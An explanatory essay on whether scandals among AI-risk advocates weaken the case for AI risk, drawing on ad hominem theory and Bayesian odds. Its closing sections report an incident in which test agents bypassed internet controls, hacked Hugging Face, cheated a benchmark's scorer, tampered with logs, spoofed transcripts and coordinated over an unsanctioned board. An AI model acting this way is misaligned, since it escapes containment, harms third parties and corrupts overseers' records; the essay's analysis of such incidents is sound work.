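# Whether misconduct by AI risk advocates undercuts the case for prioritizing AI risk

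## The argument from misconduct and the claims it targets

People who make the argument from misconduct point to bad behaviour by those who warn of an AI catastrophe, and conclude that the warnings deserve less belief, money or political attention. The behaviour includes a very large fraud, several killings and groups whose former members describe abuse. Much of it happened in or near two movements that took up the dangers of advanced AI early: effective altruism, which tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good, and the rationalist community, which formed around blogs on better reasoning. Defenders of the warnings usually answer that a bad person can hold a true belief. Both sides have made these points since at least November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, then the public face of effective altruism, turned out to have stolen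 billions of dollars from customers. The argument reached the White House in September 2026.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

The episode began early that month, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the AI company Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. According to Prospect's sceptical essay on the episode, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the probability of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay asking for a global slowdown. Sanger and Volz recount in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that alarm had been growing all summer, since AI agents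 escaped their confines and hacked into another firm.

President Trump called concern about AI risk a hoax, and his officials attacked effective altruism, the philosophy they saw behind it. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that is "pretty dystopian", and Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, collected these attacks and described the policy argument behind them, that caution would let China get ahead. The administration was not fully united. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were pressing for more scrutiny of AI. Bessent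 worried that AI-led cyberattacks could wreck the banking system, which is a smaller fear than extinction and doesn't depend on a moral philosophy.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made the fullest statement of the case in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026). He called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its adherents to Lenin's vanguard, a cadre that claims special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else comply. According to a summary in The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, Sankar contrasted Bankman-Fried's promise to give away his fortune to protect humanity from existential risk with his criminal conviction, and concluded that the movement's rhetoric can mask self-interest. In a Fox News interview that week, covered in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon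 Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), he called the movement "a doomsday cult" whose prophecies have "no rooting in a technical reality".

A week later, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families" and "possible machine minds over Americans". The adviser counted Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, though Amodei insists he is not a member. Curi and Caputo found that the adviser also made a point of mentioning Bankman-Fried, without connecting him to any of the doctrines listed in the memo.

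A bare mention leaves the reader to supply the inference. Written out, it would go something like this:

1. People who warn of an AI catastrophe, or who fund those who do, have committed serious misconduct.
2. If the people behind a warning have committed serious misconduct, the warning deserves less belief.
3. Therefore the warning of an AI catastrophe deserves less belief.

Premise 1 is secure in Bankman-Fried's case, but premise 2 is false as a universal rule, since a seismologist who embezzles from her institute has not changed what her instruments recorded. Premise 2 surely holds in some cases, so the argument depends on whether this is one of them. Sankar's reason for thinking so is that talk of existential risk was cover for self-interest in one famous case and may be cover in others, but one case is a poor guide to how often this happens. His remark on Fox News, if correct, would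 settle the matter without the Bankman-Fried case, but it would need evidence of its own. He also made it two months after OpenAI disclosed that agents in a test had broken into another company's systems, which is far short of extinction but is a technical reality.

Josh Marshall came to the same material from the other side of American politics. Writing at Talking Points Memo, he found effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism ("ERL") full of absurd ideas, and admitted that the number of AI "doomers" from that world gave him "a lot of pause". But he added that "we can’t go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine." His pause is reasonable. He concedes that he lacks the background to judge the danger himself, so he has to depend in large part on the reliability of the people warning about it. But finding them unreliable gives him no reason to think AI is safe. It only returns him to what he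 believed before he heard their warnings, and he was uncertain then.

Hostility to effective altruism is not limited to Trump's allies. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Émile Torres (2026) begins with Bankman-Fried in a long argument that the movement is "a dangerous cult", and is most worried about the billions it may receive from Anthropic's stock-market listing. By November the movement was responding publicly. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and said he saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain them.

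### The two movements and longtermism

Effective altruism started with a handful of Oxford students less than twenty years ago. Peter Singer, who talked to them, recalls in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that they had read his 1972 essay on famine and wanted to get the most out of every pound they gave. They found that some charities do hundreds of times more good than others. GiveWell, which rates charities on this basis, says that donors have directed more than $2.6 billion to the ones it recommends. Other members focused on animal suffering, and others on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. AI safety now gets the most emphasis, Robinson told AFP, but global health has received much more money for years.

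The rationalist community is the more bookish of the two. Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known its members for nearly two decades, traces it in *EA Safety* (2026) to the blog Overcoming Bias, around 2006 or 2007. Its best-known home since then has been the site LessWrong. The community's central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book on superintelligent AI. Its membership overlaps so heavily with that of effective altruism that Rao now writes of a single "EA formation".

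Many people in both movements hold longtermism, the doctrine that protecting future generations from catastrophe is a top moral priority. They reason that so many people could yet live that losing them all would outweigh almost anything happening now. A person can fear AI without being a longtermist, because if Hubinger is right about the next ten years, most of those at risk are already alive.

### Three claims that usually travel together

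Critics tend to attack all of this as one package, but it has at least three parts. The AI risk claim is the empirical claim that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. Hubinger's figure is one version of this claim.

The priority claim is that reducing this risk deserves more money, work or political attention than most other causes. It depends on the AI risk claim, and also on the assumptions that someone's work can lower the risk and that the same effort would not do more good elsewhere.

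An action-guiding view is the set of values and decision rules a person uses to decide how to act on the AI risk claim, including what she may sacrifice in doing so. Two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and disagree about whether that would excuse lying to a donor. A worldview combines the AI risk claim, the priority claim and an action-guiding view.

A doctor might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent but give everything she can spare to malaria nets, because she doubts that any available research would lower that chance. She can consistently accept the AI risk claim, reject the priority claim, and be appalled by a colleague who stole to pay for AI research.

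The Economist came close to it in an editorial that the Hindustan Times ran as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. The Economist granted that effective altruists "have a point about the technology's risks to humanity" and praised their record in predicting AI's progress. But it rejected the reasoning that even a small chance of extinction outweighs the needs of people alive today, and warned that anyone who claims to act for trillions of future people may end up justifying atrocities. It also complained that American critics of AI doomerism find it easier to attack the people who hold the view than the view itself.

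Someone can also dismiss the AI risk claim and still distrust the labs, as Cal Newport does in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He wants someone to intervene against the labs, whose people he finds "far too weird" to act reasonably. Newport too argues from people's character, but his conclusion is about how they will run their companies, and character is ordinary evidence about that.

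Separating the claims makes it easier to see which one a given attack targets. The New Republic's *Effective Altruism Is Bunk, Crypto Is Bad for the Planet*, published as FTX collapsed, targets the priority claim. It criticizes 80,000 Hours, a careers site within the movement that carried a testimonial from Bankman-Fried, for ranking AI as the world's most pressing problem and climate change seventh. That ranking may well be bad, but it would be just as bad if FTX had stayed solvent.

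### What misconduct could reveal

Critics cite several different kinds of incident. Bankman-Fried stole from FTX's customers and received a 25-year sentence. Prosecutors have charged people associated with the Zizians, a small group on the fringe of the rationalist community, with murder. In 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Former members of Leverage Research, a Californian organisation with ties to both movements, have alleged psychological abuse there. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Ian Duncan (2026) lists "abusive experiments" and "race science" in the rationalist community's past and argues that such history matters because "its alumni are asking for public trust on AI".

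How much misconduct matters to the case for AI risk depends on what the conduct could reveal, not on how serious the crime is in law. The most damaging discovery would be that evidence had been corrupted. If a researcher had invented the results of a test in which an AI system deceived its operators, everyone would have to discard those results, and the AI risk claim would lose whatever support they gave it. Nothing in the list above is of this kind; the lies at FTX were about customers' money. The closest charge in the public dispute is that the evidence for AI danger comes from one network of people and funders.

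Misconduct may instead reveal poor judgment. Effective altruists let Bankman-Fried become their standard bearer, and people who misjudged him may misjudge other things, including the technical case for AI risk. This would be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliably someone has assessed the first-order evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests. It wouldn't change the test results, but it would be a reason to give less weight to that person's opinion of them.

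Sankar himself suspects that the talk of saving humanity is a front. Some on the left share this suspicion. In October 2026 a writer in The New Republic cited an exchange Bankman-Fried had with a journalist after the collapse. As the writer read it, Bankman-Fried admitted that his altruism had served to make a scramble for wealth and power look noble. If someone doesn't believe their own warning, it is worthless as testimony, but their insincerity doesn't show whether other people giving the same warning believe it.

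Dangerous decision rules pose nearly the reverse problem, because the person sincerely believes that the stakes are large enough to justify theft or violence. Leading people to that conclusion is the most serious charge against an action-guiding view, but it has very little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Jordyn Abrams, in *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti tech violence*, blames an increasingly dangerous narrative about AI for extremist attacks, and in the same passage calls it "absolutely necessary" that AI leaders be open about the risks. Abrams wants the warnings to be sober, which is compatible with their being true.

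Some misconduct reveals only bad character, as when a man who believes in AI risk cheats on his taxes to buy a boat.

One event can fit several of these descriptions. FTX raises a question about character if Bankman-Fried stole out of greed, about decision rules if he stole because he had calculated that the expected good outweighed the theft, and about sincerity if he only pretended to be altruistic. In each case, it also raises a question about the judgment of the people around him who failed to notice. A critic who cites FTX therefore has to argue for one reading over the others, and few of the attacks of 2026 did so.

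### How far a scandal should move a belief

Suppose the critic has done that work. How much should the scandal then count? The odds form of Bayes' rule gives an exact answer, provided one can supply the inputs:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50 percent is odds of 1 and 75 percent is odds of 3. Prior odds are the odds before the news and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the news is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule comes from writing Bayes' theorem twice, for a claim H and for its negation, given evidence E:

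P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E), the awkward overall probability of the evidence, and leaves the odds form.

A hypothetical person thinks the AI risk claim is as likely to be true as false, so her prior odds are 1. She then learns of a scandal among its advocates, which she judges had a probability of 0.12 if the claim is false and 0.10 if it is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.12, or about 0.83. Since her prior odds were 1, her posterior odds are also about 0.83, which is a probability of 0.83 / 1.83, or about 45 percent. The scandal is evidence against the claim and lowers her probability that it is true by about five percentage points.

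The size of her update does not depend on how shocking the scandal was. If the scandal had been a hundred times rarer, with probabilities of 0.0012 and 0.0010, the ratio and the answer would be the same. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and she should not change her estimate. For a single scandal to lower her estimate from 50 percent to 10 percent, it would have to be nine times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. Each further scandal multiplies the odds again, but its ratio must be calculated taking the earlier scandals as known, and two scandals with a common cause may count for little more than one.

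The answer also depends on which claim H stands for. H could be the claim that a movement's decision rules make fraud among its members more likely. The same scandal might then have a probability of 0.12 if H is true and 0.04 if it is false. That ratio of 3 should move someone from 50 percent confidence in H to 75 percent. One fraud can therefore be strong evidence about a view on how to act while being nearly worthless as evidence about AI.

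To argue for a ratio well below 1 on the AI risk claim, a critic needs a link between the scandal and being wrong about AI. The obvious one is that credulity, vanity or deceit leads people to believe a false prediction, and that these traits also produce scandals. A defender will reply that young, rich and loosely governed movements produce scandals whether or not their beliefs are true, which puts the ratio close to 1. The two can agree on all the facts about Bankman-Fried and on the arithmetic, and still disagree about the ratio.

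## When a speaker's conduct is evidence about what the speaker says

A juror should take a witness's record of perjury into account, and lawyers attack the honesty of witnesses every day. Yet logic textbooks list the ad hominem argument, which answers a claim by pointing to a fact about the person who makes it, among the fallacies, because a claim is true or false no matter who makes it. If nothing else mattered, the likelihood ratio for any scandal would be 1, and the juror would have no reason to consider the perjury. Many argumentation theorists have therefore given up the textbook view, though they disagree about what should replace it.

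### Personal attacks and the genetic fallacy

Textbooks distinguish three forms of ad hominem argument. The abusive form points to a fault of character or intellect, as when someone dismisses Bankman-Fried's worries about AI because he was a thief. The circumstantial form alleges self-interest or bias, for example that Amodei calls AI powerful because he runs a company that sells it. The tu quoque (Latin for "you too") turns a criticism back on the critic, as when someone asks a researcher who fears AI why he takes a salary to build it. The researcher may not believe his own warning, or he may think that someone worse would take the job.

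The genetic fallacy, which is broader, treats the origin of a belief as settling whether the belief is true. Someone who rejects the AI risk claim simply because it spread through blogs and science fiction commits this fallacy. A fallacious ad hominem argument makes the same mistake with a person as the origin. Origins can still matter. If a man's only reason to believe in a buried treasure is a map, and he learns that a novelist drew the map for a story, he should stop digging. If he has already dug up a gold coin, the news about the map matters much less.

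The meanings of these labels vary. *In Defence of Virtue* (Aberdein 2014) distinguishes five senses of "ad hominem". Its most useful distinction is between attacks that rebut a claim, by giving a reason to think it false, and attacks that undercut it, by only taking away a reason to think it true.

### Whether a personal attack is a fallacy

Hitchcock (2006), in *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy*, departs furthest from the textbooks. He takes a standard definition of a fallacy, a common mistake in reasoning that tends to deceive, and looks for real personal attacks that fit it. In 1970 a member of the Canadian parliament insisted that a government plane could reach Biafra with the proper stops. Pierre Trudeau, the prime minister, replied that it wouldn't have to stop if the member came along and breathed into the tank. Trudeau was calling him a drunk, but he drew no conclusion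 from the insult, so he made no mistake in reasoning.

One of Hitchcock's more serious examples is from 2005, when Howard Barker, a Canadian government scientist, told an audience that people with much to lose were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock later suggested that this was a warning to scrutinize the critics' arguments, and Barker agreed. As a warning, the remark is sound. Hitchcock concludes that, in general, real attacks on a person either raise a fair doubt about credibility or are not reasoning at all.

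Under his definition, whether an attack is a fallacy depends heavily on what the attacker meant. Barker first answered, in the lecture hall, that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. He accepted the modest reading later, after Hitchcock offered it to him. The adviser whose memo mentioned Bankman-Fried without drawing any conclusion would commit no fallacy under this definition, even if every reader drew a bad conclusion from it.

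Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, keeps ad hominem as a category but attaches conditions to it. In his scheme, the attacker says that someone has a bad character and concludes that nobody should accept that person's argument. A hearer should ask how good the evidence for the accusation is, whether character is relevant in this kind of discussion, and whether the attacker wants to reject the claim outright or only to give the speaker's word less weight.

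Whether a speaker's conduct counts as evidence depends mostly on its relevance, which Walton defined narrowly in an earlier book. He allowed attacks on character when people are deliberating about what to do, but thought them "outrageously out of place" in a physics journal's debate about whether a particle exists. Under his rule, a scandal could count against the priority claim, which is about what to do, but never against the AI risk claim, which is factual.

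The rule is too strict, though it would be convenient for people who warn about AI. In *Attacking Character*, Battaly (2010) points out that when physicists skew their results to win grants, their claims are less likely to be true, however theoretical the subject. She holds that a hearer may discount a speaker's word if the speaker's faculties are unreliable, as with a colour-blind man who says that the getaway car was red. A hearer may also do so if the speaker has an intellectual vice such as dogmatism, or if on this occasion she failed to do what a careful thinker would have done, like a doctor who diagnoses a bacterial infection and ignores the negative tests.

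Neither cruelty nor bad motives are on the list. The television doctor House insults his patients and violates their privacy, but he nearly always gets the diagnosis right, and Battaly thinks his patients should believe him. She says James Watson and Francis Crick wanted fame and a Nobel prize, but still came to know the structure of DNA because they did the work a careful scientist would have done. The same could be true of a researcher who studies the dangers of AI to get publicity. Even when an attack on a speaker succeeds, Battaly concludes only that hearers should not believe the speaker's claim "solely on her say-so". They may not conclude that the claim is false or refuse to consider the speaker's reasons.

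Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, accepts much of this but thinks Battaly's theory is unnecessary. Battaly derives her verdicts from an account of knowledge on which a person knows something only by using reliable faculties or by acting as an intellectually virtuous person would. Bondy needs only the ordinary idea that new evidence can cancel old evidence. People usually tell the truth, so a speaker's assertion is some evidence for what is asserted. A hearer who discovers that the speaker reached the belief in an unreliable way loses that evidence but keeps any other evidence she has. He argues that traits such as open-mindedness are virtues because they help people give and recognise good arguments, so they can't be what makes an argument good.

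Bondy seems to have the stronger argument. His account covers speakers who have no vice, such as an honest witness who was standing too far from the road. It also fits the odds form of Bayes' rule, which has no separate term for character.

### Testimony and argument

How much a speaker's conduct matters depends largely on whether she is testifying or arguing. A person who testifies asks her hearers to take her word, while a person who argues gives them reasons they can check for themselves. Good reasons stay good even if she turns out to be a crook. Bondy quotes the philosopher Gary Jason on hearers who judge an arguer's character because they have no time to gather more evidence. In Jason's view, they have stopped evaluating an argument and are "only deciding whether to accept his or her testimony". That may be sensible, but they should recognize that they are judging testimony rather than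 the argument.

Most real arguments contain some testimony, since an arguer normally asks her audience to trust her about at least some of her premises. Bondy allows attacks on character to undercut those premises, but not the step from premises to conclusion, which nobody has to take on trust. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, gives character a larger role because, outside mathematics, one new fact can ruin a good inference. Young people with book bags on a campus are probably students, unless they are also wearing visitor badges. An audience that can't see the badges has to trust the arguer to mention them, so her honesty and diligence matter even when all her premises are true. The same applies to a laboratory report that an AI system deceived its testers. Anyone can follow the reasoning, but until someone repeats the test, readers are trusting the researchers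 to have run it as they describe and to have mentioned any runs in which the system did not deceive them.

Knowing who is speaking can also help a reader find the error in an argument. Aberdein discusses a tweet which said that 18 British cabinet ministers were millionaires and would therefore each get a £42,000 tax cut. The argument looks valid, but it uses "millionaire" in two senses. The account bore the name of a veteran Labour politician, and Labour had started using the word for people who earn a million pounds a year, whereas most people use it for those who own a million. A reader who knew this would spot the switch in meaning more quickly, but she could then explain the error without mentioning the author.

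### When misconduct lowers the odds

The arithmetic of the previous section shows how perjury in one case can be evidence about a car in another. A witness says that the getaway car was red, and before hearing her the jury thought this as likely as not. Suppose that nine witnesses in ten are honest. They say "red" 90 percent of the time if the car was red and 10 percent of the time if it was not. The tenth is a liar who says "red" half the time either way. The probability that a witness says "red" is then:

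if the car was red: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

if it was not: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

Her statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.86 / 0.14, or about 6, so it raises the jury's confidence from 50 to 86 percent. Then the jury learns that she is a liar. Liars make up about 6 percent (0.05 / 0.86) of witnesses who say "red" when the car was red, and about 36 percent (0.05 / 0.14) of those who say it when the car was some other colour. The news that she is a liar is therefore about six times as probable if her statement is false, and it returns the jury's confidence to 50 percent.

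The jury's confidence shouldn't fall below 50 percent, because her lying isn't evidence that her claim is false. To push it lower, a lawyer would need a witness who is wrong more often than right. Battaly adapts the example of a man who regularly mistakes red for green and green for red. If he says that the car was red, the jury should conclude that it was green. Mizrahi (2010) reports in *Take My Advice—I Am Not Following It* that the logician Merrilee Salmon accepts the inference from "he says so" to "it is false" only when most of what the speaker says on that subject is false, and that she thinks such speakers are rare. For the FTX fraud to count directly against the AI risk claim, someone would have to show that most of what the claim's advocates say about AI is false.

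Three questions follow for any case of misconduct:

1. Does the claim rest on the speaker's word?
2. Does the misconduct concern the trait that hearers are relying on?
3. Given that the speaker has made the claim, is the misconduct more probable if the claim is false?

The last question expresses the likelihood ratio in words, and strictly a critic needs to answer only that one. The other two are quick ways to notice when the ratio must be close to 1. The perjured witness fails on all three, so the jury should disregard her.

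A proof can be accepted even if its author is a murderer, because other mathematicians can check it. André Bloch, a French mathematician, killed his brother, uncle and aunt in 1917 and spent the rest of his life in an asylum, where he proved results in complex analysis that still carry his name. A mathematician who has checked one of his proofs learns nothing more about the theorem from hearing about the murders. Even if the proof were so long that she had to take part of it on faith, she would be relying on his skill and care as a mathematician, and the murders are very weak evidence about those.

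An accountant who cheats on his own taxes is harder to classify. Most clients can't judge his advice themselves, so they rely on his honesty as well as his knowledge. He may know the rules better than his honest colleagues do. If he tells a client that she can deduct her holiday as a business trip, she should get a second opinion, since a tax cheat would give just this kind of false advice. If he tells her that she owes more than she thought, his cheating hardly matters, because cheats don't usually err in that direction. His misconduct and her reliance on him are the same in both cases, which differ only in the likelihood ratio. She can also ask which rule he has in mind and read it herself, so that she is assessing an argument instead of relying on his testimony.

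### Bostrom's email and *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularise the AI risk claim. In January 2023 Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, disclosed an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, in his early twenties. In it he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. He apologised and repudiated the email, but many critics complained that he had not plainly rejected the claim about intelligence.

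Much of the book's case rests on two ideas. The first is that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a highly capable machine could have almost any goal. The second is that almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom argues for both at length and doesn't ask readers to take his word for either. Other philosophers and computer scientists have disputed both ideas without needing to mention his character, and a racist email doesn't help decide who is right.

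Bostrom's email was a failure of intellectual care as well as a moral failing. In it he made a sweeping empirical claim on a contested subject, with much more confidence than he had grounds for, and Battaly allows hearers to count failures of this kind. A reader could reasonably give less weight to his bare opinions as a result, including his opinion of how likely a catastrophe is. She might check most carefully his pages on raising human intelligence by selecting embryos, where a mistaken belief about intelligence and heredity could cause the most error. The adjustment should be small for the AI risk claim, because he wrote the email eighteen years before the book and on another subject, and there is no obvious reason he would have been more likely to write it if advanced AI is harmless.

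The email does more to undermine trust in Bostrom's views about what people should do, which are separate from his claim about AI risk. Aikin notes that someone with the wrong values may be the wrong person to trust about which errors would be serious, even when he offers arguments and data. Anyone who let Bostrom decide whose interests should count when humanity protects its future would be relying on the values that the email calls into question.

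### What audiences do with a personal attack

Few people who hear about a scandal work through questions like these. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, asked 439 college students, and 199 adults in a second experiment, for their attitudes to a series of scientific claims. With each claim, participants read an attack on its empirical basis, an attack on the scientist who made it, or both. The personal attacks seemed to harm a claim about as much as the attacks on its evidence, and an alleged conflict of interest seemed to do as much harm as an allegation of fraud. *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques* (Fradera, 2018) reports that some attacks were more damaging than others, but that an allegation of past bad behaviour made a claim look suspect whether or not the behaviour was directly relevant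 to it.

The participants were mostly in the position of the jury. They had a claim and the word of a scientist, and few of them could have checked the research, so this result is not proof that people are irrational. A scientist's past fraud is a reason to doubt his next result, even on another topic. The equal effect of a conflict of interest is harder to defend. An allegation of fraud, if true, removes the evidence, while a conflict of interest is only a reason to look at the evidence more carefully, since many scientists with such conflicts report their results honestly.

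Barnes himself was cautious about the finding, telling PsyPost (2018) that "we need to wait for some form of replication". He also suggested that if conflicts of interest really are this powerful, they may explain some of the success of anti-vaccine groups, which seem to mention them often. Accusing vaccine researchers of working for drug companies is easier than finding a flaw in a trial, and if Barnes is right, it may work just as well.

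Garssen and two colleagues repeatedly found that ordinary speakers judge direct personal attacks unreasonable in a discussion. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes one explanation for why such attacks work anyway, which is that they can pass for legitimate questions about an expert's authority. "Why should we listen to him about AI?" might be a request for credentials or a reminder that he once worked for FTX.

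Aikin thinks people are also bad at telling which attacks are relevant. Most people judge reasoning more kindly when they already accept its conclusion, so they tend to see attacks on their opponents as relevant and attacks on their friends as smears. He cites an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, some of them with hostile comments underneath. Those who had already taken a side became more extreme if they saw the comments. He advises avoiding personal attacks, even relevant ones, wherever there is other evidence to discuss. This is good advice for a public debate but hard to follow for someone like Marshall, who has to decide whom to trust. Marshall could at least ask whether the fraud would have made him more afraid of AI if Bankman-Fried had been a loud sceptic about AI risk.

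## How much of the AI risk case can be checked without trusting its advocates

Marshall has to rely on other people's word about AI, but more for some parts of the case than for others. Some of it concerns events that several parties witnessed, or tests that other people can repeat. The rest consists of opinions about the future. A scandal among the advocates should weaken those opinions much more than the evidence from events and tests.

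### Screening off

Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines that Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from Charles, a teenage delinquent. Arthur sensibly believes Barry and doubts Charles. He then asks both for a full technical case, finds the two cases equally good, and looks up the references. Yudkowsky argues that if Arthur understands the subject, Barry's fame and Charles's arrest record should now count for very little.

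Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for 10 percent of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90 percent of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent (0.1 × 0.9). Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90 percent. The sprinkler "screens off" the night, meaning that learning it is also night should not change her estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

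An expert's opinion works in a similar way. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and the evidence leads experts to believe it. Their belief is therefore a sign of evidence that a listener hasn't seen, and once she has seen the evidence she no longer needs the sign. Let H be the claim, A the complete argument for it, and S any fact about the speaker, such as her fame or her conviction for fraud. The argument screens off the speaker when

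P(H | A, S) = P(H | A)

This is the same as saying that S has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who already knows A:

P(S | H, A) / P(S | not-H, A) = 1

Yudkowsky is one of the best-known people warning about AI, so he has an interest in the principle that arguments should be judged separately from the reputations of the people who make them. But readers can check the algebra behind it without trusting him.

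The condition is demanding, because A has to include everything that bears on the claim and the listener has to be able to assess it. Yudkowsky concedes that this never quite happens. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a listener can't tell from an argument what the speaker missed. Some steps also depend on a feel for the subject that takes decades to acquire. In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson added that the arguments people present are often "only a small fraction of what convinced" them. A later commenter was more worried that audiences often think they can follow a technical dispute when they can't, and so are taken in by popular cranks.

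Selective presentation, the problem Aikin raised with his visitor badges, is the limit on checking that matters most for misconduct. An advocate may accurately describe only the five most alarming tests out of two hundred, and a known deceiver is more likely to have done so. S therefore still carries information after a reader has checked every sentence of A.

### An argument with one premise on trust

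An invented example shows how much can depend on the author. A reader is considering an argument that a company's new AI system will cause a serious accident. She has checked three of its premises: that the system can break into ordinary computer networks, that it has ignored instructions in tests, and that the company is about to let it into its customers' networks. She puts the probability that all three are true at 0.6. The fourth premise is that the company's safeguards will fail. She can't test the safeguards, so she relies on an author who says he has studied them, and gives this premise a probability of 0.8 if the other three are true. The probability that the whole argument holds is then

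0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Then she learns that the author has lied to his donors. She stops taking his word, and with nothing else to go on puts the fourth premise at 0.5:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

The loss of 18 percentage points is serious, but it comes entirely from the one premise she took on trust. The odds on that premise fall from 4:1 to 1:1, a quarter of what they were, and the odds on the conclusion fall from about 0.92:1 to 0.43:1, a little under half. The 0.30 is the probability that all of this argument's premises are true. The accident could also happen in some other way, so she should put its probability at 0.30 or higher.

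She could also have an engineer with no connection to the author test the safeguards. If she then put the fourth premise at 0.7, her probability for the conclusion would be 0.42, whatever she thought of the author. But she might suspect that the author chose which facts to show her. For example, the company may have already fixed the fault that made the system ignore instructions. That suspicion would put her 0.6 in doubt too, and she would need to look for what he left out.

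### The evidence from the Hugging Face attack

The real case for AI risk is a similar mixture. Its advocates claim that AI systems can do serious damage and sometimes act against the wishes of the people running them. They also claim that the systems will become far more capable before anyone learns to prevent this, and that people could not undo the resulting catastrophe. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is relevant to the first two claims, and outsiders can check much of what happened.

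During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI had been running the models with reduced safeguards, so the attack is weaker evidence about the models the public uses.

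OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three investigators, who worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings in a post with the same title. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the ExploitGym test. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of them joined the attack, and 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the raw records needed checking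 too.

Nobody can rerun the events of July 2026, so most readers have to rely on testimony, but it comes from parties with different interests. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its account of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks, according to an update on its incident page (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face wrote its own post-mortem. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face had support from outside forensic specialists. It also notes that OpenAI revised its account as it learned more, which Dubach doesn't count against the company because it dated its corrections. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, was struck that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. One might expect the victim of an attack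 to describe it more harshly, so his comments are a reason to think that Hugging Face wasn't exaggerating.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation more than the word "independent" suggests. It chose the investigators and, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. It also redacted their report, although METR, which took no payment, said the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR about what was redacted, and OpenAI about most of what happened before July 7.

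### Why an admission counts for more

OpenAI's disclosures about the earlier period were embarrassing. The company conceded in its technical report that it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and had failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

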